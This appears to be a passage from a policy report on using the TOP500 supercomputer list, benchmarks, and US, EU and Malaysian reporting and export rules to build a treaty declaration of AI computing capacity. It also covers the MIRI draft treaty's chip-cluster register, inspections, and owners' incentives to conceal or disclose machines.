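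HPL-MxP is a much weaker register than the TOP500. Lockwood noted in June 2025 that nobody submitted an HPL-MxP result alone, so it added no machines to the TOP500's. Many owners of listed machines don't take part. Eagle, HPC6 and Alps are in the top ten on HPL but not on HPL-MxP. At a third of its 16-bit peak, Eagle would score about 4.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP and rank sixth (own arithmetic), so Microsoft almost certainly didn't submit a result.

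HPL-MxP also doesn't test training, which repeats millions of smaller multiplications, constantly reads new data and exchanges updates between chips after every step. MLPerf Training, a separate industry benchmark, comes closer by measuring how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Lockwood reports that CoreWeave, IBM and Nvidia ran it in 2025 on 624 nodes of a large cluster called Carina, which doesn't seem to have an HPL result. But MLPerf is voluntary too, and a result covers only the part of a cluster that its owner chose to use.

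### What peak speeds leave out

The choice of number format can change the order of two machines. AMD's MI250X is no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, whereas Nvidia's chips are twice as fast. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, Frontier falls from 14,900 H100-equivalents to 7,400, while CHIE-4 stays at 9,300 and overtakes it. LineShine rises from 11,100 to about 22,000, because its processor is four times as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers (own arithmetic). LineShine's peak is itself inexact, because Dongarra's total for the machine is about 8 percent lower than his figure per node implies.

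Advertised speeds often use still shorter number formats. Nvidia advertises 7 exaflop/s of "AI for science" for its Rubin rack, but 144 chips at the dense FP8 speed would reach 2.5 exaflop/s (own arithmetic). The company is presumably counting 4-bit operations. Dividing the 7 exaflop/s by the H100's 16-bit speed would give about 7,100 H100-equivalents, while comparing 8-bit speeds gives about 1,270 (own arithmetic).

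Peak speeds also don't account for memory. The H100 and the H200 count the same in H100-equivalents because they have the same GPU, but the H200 has more and faster memory. This matters most for running a trained language model, since the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Two clusters with equal peak speeds could therefore serve quite different numbers of users. The list's hardware descriptions often include the memory size, as in "H200 SXM5 141 GB", but not the memory speed.

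The network matters most in training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. LineShine's network carries 1.6 terabits a second to each node. JUPITER's entry lists four 200-gigabit links per node, which is half as much capacity, and each JUPITER node is eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine therefore has about 16 times as much network capacity relative to its computing speed (own arithmetic). Although its individual processors are slow by AI standards, the figure of 11,100 H100-equivalents may understate its performance on jobs with heavy communication between nodes.

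## Building a declaration with the list as one source

Reporting a computer to the TOP500 is voluntary, so a baseline declaration would need data that owners are required to supply. Governments have begun to impose reporting requirements, but most of them concern electricity or exports. The one American rule that would have produced a regular record of clusters apparently never took effect.

### Existing duties to report computing capacity

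In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Department of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It covered clusters with internal networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and a peak above 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

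The proposal did not specify a number format. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 51,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. El Capitan would reach 44 percent of the 16-bit threshold (own calculation). The rule would therefore have missed most scientific machines. It did not exempt them, however, and its definition of a company could include universities and research centres. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or AI models.

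The proposal had some features worth copying. Owners would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so the government would have learned of a cluster before it was running. An owner with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the rule, would have kept the answers confidential.

But the proposed rule would have been less useful than the order for an opening inventory, because it applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, while the order also covered already owning one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect might have had nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and no final rule seems to have followed.

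The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) is in force and requires operators to report each year on any data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators report the site's owner, operator, municipality, opening month, floor area and energy use, but not its chips. Only the Commission and the country concerned can see the figures for a single site, and the public gets national and EU totals.

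A revised regulation would make part of this public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a draft from July 2026 under which each site would get a published efficiency label from August 2027. Data centres that support defence would be exempt, so a weapons laboratory's computer would presumably stay out of the database. The member states and the European Parliament still had to approve the draft. A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would have the EU monitor computing capacity and demand, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

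In November 2026 the United States returned to the subject through export controls. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million "total processing performance" (TPP) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because its speed doubles when the operand length halves. The threshold equals about 758 H100s (own arithmetic).

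The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It won't produce a register, though. Suppliers apply for licences one transaction at a time, and the only regular reports Katten describes are monthly ones on shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected effective date.

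Malaysia has announced a disclosure requirement that is closer to an inventory. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that data centres there will have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The trade minister also wants to know who is behind each site. He didn't say whether operators would have to give chip models or serial numbers.

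California requires more reporting on data centres' electricity than on their chips. From January 2027, qualifying data centres must report their size, electrical capacity and energy use to the state's energy commission, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026). A bill in Congress, H.R. 9183, would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.

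The table compares the measures that have a stated threshold and includes the draft treaty described in the next part. The figures in the H100 column are this report's own calculations. For the two power thresholds, they are based on the power per chip of JUPITER and Nebius's ISEG2 during their HPL runs.

| Measure | Threshold | Roughly how many H100s | Who reports | Who sees the reports | Status |
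|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 operations a second | 51,000–101,000 | Owners in the US | US government | Revoked |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | The same, with a network above 300 gigabits a second | 51,000–101,000 | Owners in the US, quarterly | US government | Apparently never adopted |
| EU data-centre regulation (2024) | 500 kilowatts | 470–750 | Operators, yearly | Commission and member state; totals are public | In force |
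| US export rule (2026) | 12 million TPP for one restricted customer | 758 | Suppliers, by licence application | US government | Released in November 2026 |
| H.R. 9183 (2026) | 50 megawatts | 47,000–75,000 | Operators, yearly | Public, except trade secrets | Pending |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Governments, every 90 days | Treaty body | Proposal only |

A machine with about 73 H100s can enter the TOP500, so the list can include smaller machines than any official measure in the table. For JUPITER and other large European machines, the EU database is probably the most useful addition to the list, because reporting is compulsory and already under way.

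### What the treaty proposals would register

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each government to register every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network that connects them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

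A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters for chips like the H200, which is no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes. Ten H200s would exceed it (own arithmetic). The draft includes "every supercomputer" in its examples of covered clusters, and its notes say that any chips above the threshold count if someone could configure them to train or run AI. LineShine would therefore be covered even though it has no accelerators.

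The draft does not generally exempt scientific machines. They could keep running simulations in declared and monitored buildings, but the draft would ban AI training above 10^24 operations on any machine unless the treaty's technical body allowed an exception. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach this limit. JUPITER could reach it in about a day at half its 16-bit peak (own arithmetic). Even an accurate register, updated every 90 days, could not reveal such a run, so the draft also requires inspectors to monitor what the chips are doing.

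Under one clause of the draft, governments would try to keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers to make monitoring easier. This would be awkward for research centres. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, for example, has both an accelerated part and a general-purpose part, and many of its users presumably need both. According to the draft's notes, the separation isn't strictly necessary.

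The draft's articles on definitions and chip consolidation don't use the TOP500. The draft proposes finding chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence, open sources, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. The list would be one of the open sources. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The list could help most in the middle of that range, where a machine is too small to stand out in a satellite image but large enough for a university to want it ranked.

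Other studies focus more on checking a declaration than compiling one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that satellites, import data and energy records can reveal large sites but are weak against deliberate concealment. It also finds that inspections are more reliable but need the host's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. This is encouraging for scientific machines, since many public centres already admit visitors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has an appendix on verifying non-AI work in AI data centres. An inspector would face this problem if an operator described a training run as a climate model.

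### A working procedure

Compilers could start by merging the current TOP500 with past editions. The 16 editions since 2019 contain 8,000 entries, most of them repeats (own arithmetic). Merging would recover machines that have dropped off the list, including the web-hosting clusters of the late 2010s. The compilers could set aside most of those clusters after checking for accelerators that the entries leave out. Merging would not add machines that nobody submitted, or clusters of chips like the B300 that score too low to enter.

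Each government would then receive its own entries as a partly completed form. It would have to confirm or correct each entry, or state that the machine was gone, and add whatever was missing. A government with nothing to add would have to say so in writing. This should catch most honest errors, such as unrecorded upgrades, duplicate entries and dismantled machines that are still listed. A government could still hide a machine, but it would have to make a false statement to do so.

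Owners shouldn't be able to answer just "gone" for a machine with modern accelerators, because they may have sold the accelerators. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken and retired chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. A declaration could apply the same rule, with the owner providing either a certificate of destruction or the buyer's name.

The next step would be to compare the forms with evidence from outside the governments that filed them. Three sources would be useful.

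*Chip sales* are the best check on totals, though they don't give locations. Sales records don't cover smuggled chips and are little help with LineShine, whose chip maker is undisclosed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location tracking for exported American chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that a House committee has passed it and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version. The Act would help with new exports but not with chips that owners already have.

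*Power records* can show that a declared site is much too small or that an undeclared one exists, but they are a poor way to count chips. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's argument that deriving the number of accelerators from power use is "virtually impossible". The TOP500's figures support a milder version of this claim. JUPITER drew 671 watts per GH200 in its HPL run, including each chip's share of the rest of the machine, while ISEG2 drew 1,062 watts per H200. A reading of 15.8 megawatts could therefore mean 23,500 GH200s or 15,000 H200s, and the two chips have the same 16-bit speed (own arithmetic). Power records are more useful for estimating the number of chips once the operator has declared the model.

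*Scientific papers* would catch OceanLight and probably Tianhe-3, but not machines without academic users.

Finally, inspectors would visit all the largest machines and a random sample of the others. Suppose 300 smaller machines remain and the inspectors visit 30. If 30 of the 300 declarations are false, the inspectors have a 96 percent chance of visiting at least one of those machines. If only three are false, the chance falls to 27 percent (own arithmetic). Random visits can therefore deter widespread cheating, but they are likely to miss a single hidden expansion. Because they cover only declared machines, inspectors would also need the right to demand access to a suspected site at short notice, which Scher and colleagues' draft gives them.

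*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no inspections and relied entirely on each side's own satellites and similar means. An agreement on computing could begin the same way with the largest AI sites, but this approach would work badly for scientific machines, most of which are too small to identify from above.

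### A sample record for JUPITER Booster

The table shows how much the TOP500 could fill in if the German government had to file a record for JUPITER Booster, the fifth-ranked machine in the June 2026 data file from Meuer and colleagues. I calculated the figures for chips, memory and AI throughput.

| Field | What the list supplies | What another source must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | System ID 180357, usable as a cross-reference | A permanent number from the treaty body, fixed to the hardware |
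| Owner and operator | "EuroHPC/FZJ" | Which of the two owns it and which runs it, with a contact |
| Location | Juelich, Germany | Street address, building and floor plan |
| Start of operation | 2025 | The month, which the EU database should have |
| Hardware | BullSequana XH3000 with Nvidia GH200 chips | Nothing, if the operator confirms it |
| Accelerators | At least 23,536, calculated from the core count | The number installed, from delivery records and a count |
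| Serial numbers | Nothing | A full list from the manufacturer and operator |
| Spare chips | Nothing | Stock records |
| Memory | At least 4.1 petabytes, from the size of the HPL problem | The installed amount |
| Network | Four 200-gigabit InfiniBand links per node | Connections to other machines on the site |
| AI throughput | About 23,500 H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's published speed | The number format that the treaty prescribes |
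| Power | 15.8 megawatts during HPL | Maximum power and monthly meter readings |
| Use | "Research" | Shares of time for simulation, AI training and other work |
| Reference date | Edition of 22 June 2026, without a date for the HPL run | The date on which all the figures were true |

The list supplies some information for 12 of the 14 fields, but it completes only the hardware field. This information is useful for recognising the machine and estimating its size. It is much less useful to an inspector in the hall, who would want to know which racks belong to the machine and whether any chips are missing or extra.

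The word "Booster" in the name also suggests that the entry describes one part of a larger installation, so the record should list any other partitions and whether they share its network. Otherwise, the government could later add accelerators to a neighbouring partition and describe them as existing equipment.

JUPITER is also an easy case because its entry has both a town and a power figure. Eagle's entry has neither, and the list would supply nothing for OceanLight.

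### Benchmark runs in front of inspectors

An inspector who doubted JUPITER's record could ask to watch an HPL run with fresh random numbers and an independent clock.

A run with as many equations as the machine's listed result would take a little over two hours and use about 50,000 chip-hours, worth $150,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The operator would also have to stop other jobs and test the machine first. If that took the machine out of service for two days, the cost would be $3.4 million, or about half a percent of its annual capacity (own arithmetic). A public centre could afford that once, but probably wouldn't want to repeat it every 90 days.

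A successful run would be good evidence against an inflated declaration. If JUPITER had only 15,000 GH200s, their combined FP64 peak would be 0.78 exaflop/s, so they couldn't reach the listed score of one exaflop/s in FP64. But the inspector would have to control the software. If the operator secretly stored the matrix in 16-bit numbers and refined the answer afterwards, as HPL-MxP allows, the run would need a quarter of the memory. About a quarter of the chips could then hold the problem and still match the declared score (own arithmetic), and the answer would pass the accuracy check.

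A run is much less useful for finding chips that the owner has held back. The operator could switch off some racks, describe them as broken or keep chips in a storeroom. Five percent of JUPITER's accelerators is 1,177 chips, more than 70 times the cluster size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Hiding them would lower the score by about 5 percent (own arithmetic), well within the normal variation between machines with the same chip.

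Counting chips and comparing their serial numbers with delivery records would be cheaper than witnessing a run, and would detect both overstated and understated capacity. A witnessed run makes sense mainly when a government claims more capacity than sales or power records support, or when the inspector can't identify the chips. LineShine might be such a case. Weapons laboratories might also accept a run more readily than a request for job records, because solving random equations reveals nothing about warheads. Inspectors would still have to enter the building, however.

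HPL-MxP would be the better test for clusters built mainly for AI. A problem of the same size would take about 16 minutes at JUPITER's HPL-MxP speed (own calculation). The objection about hidden chips applies here too.

### How obligations would affect disclosure

Owners submit machines to the TOP500 because a high rank brings publicity, helps to justify public spending and sells hardware. A limit on AI chips would reverse this incentive. Under MIRI's draft, an entry would identify a machine that needs monitoring and whose chips the owner can't move without notice. Owners who expected such a rule would have a reason to stay off the list before the rule took effect, perhaps as soon as negotiations began.

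China withdrew from the list, probably for fear of sanctions, which shows that owners can stop submitting systems even without a treaty. Commercial owners have even less to lose by staying away, since few of them submit anything now. The latest edition has only 27 new systems, so it would not take many refusals to make the list useless for tracking new machines.

The editions already published would stay useful for some time, because an owner can't withdraw a machine from copies that other people hold. Anyone planning a baseline should therefore save dated copies of all the data files before governments start to negotiate. But supercomputers often last only five or six years, so by the end of a long negotiation many of the entries would describe scrapped hardware.

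Compulsory reporting is the most obvious way to keep owners from leaving the list. If the law requires them to declare a machine whether or not it is listed, they gain nothing by leaving, and those who want publicity can keep submitting. This should work well for companies and universities in countries that enforce their laws. It does little about governments that hide their own machines, because they would have to enforce the law against themselves. The owners most likely to drop out would then be those with something to conceal, so the list would lose much of its value as an independent check.

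National reporting rules can also be revoked quickly, as Executive Order 14110 was. A treaty obligation would be harder for one president to cancel, and the treaty body would notice if the reports stopped.

Confidential filing would reassure companies, which object to competitors seeing their capacity. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* describes confidentiality as one of the most notable difficulties with the EU's reporting rules, even though those rules already keep the figures for individual sites secret. Arms control provides a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified part of the 1991 START treaty.

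China's laboratories presumably fear the American government, so keeping declarations secret from the public wouldn't address their concern. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China together control the council that oversees the body holding the registers. A useful promise would have to forbid governments from using declarations to choose targets for sanctions or export controls. That would be hard to enforce, because officials can't forget what they have read, and a government could always say it had learned of the machine some other way.

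Secrecy also makes verification harder. Scientists, journalists and groups such as Epoch AI have found many of the machines that official or voluntary lists omit, but they can't point out gaps in a register they aren't allowed to read. Publishing totals by country, as the EU does, would be a reasonable compromise. Outsiders could compare a national total with chip sales, while only inspectors would see each machine's address and serial numbers.

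*Exemptions for declared machines only* would give owners an incentive to declare them. A weather service that declared its computer could keep using it for forecasts, while inspectors would treat an undeclared machine of the same size as a violation. The benefit would grow if owners of undeclared machines couldn't buy replacement parts. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster.

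Companies might then declare AI clusters as scientific machines, so the exemption would have to cover a stated number of chips and depend on job records. Governments would also have to decide how to treat owners who declare late. If they punished every omission from the first filing, owners who discovered a forgotten cluster would have a reason not to report it, so a period for corrections without penalty would be sensible.

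Of the three, exemptions seem the most promising for scientific machines, but they depend on the other two. An exemption is worth having only if undeclared machines are illegal, and weapons laboratories and companies won't apply for one if the details become public. Even together, the three measures won't persuade a government that wants a secret machine for AI and thinks it can hide one. China is more likely to declare OceanLight, because foreign governments already know about it, and omitting it would risk an accusation of cheating without keeping the machine secret.
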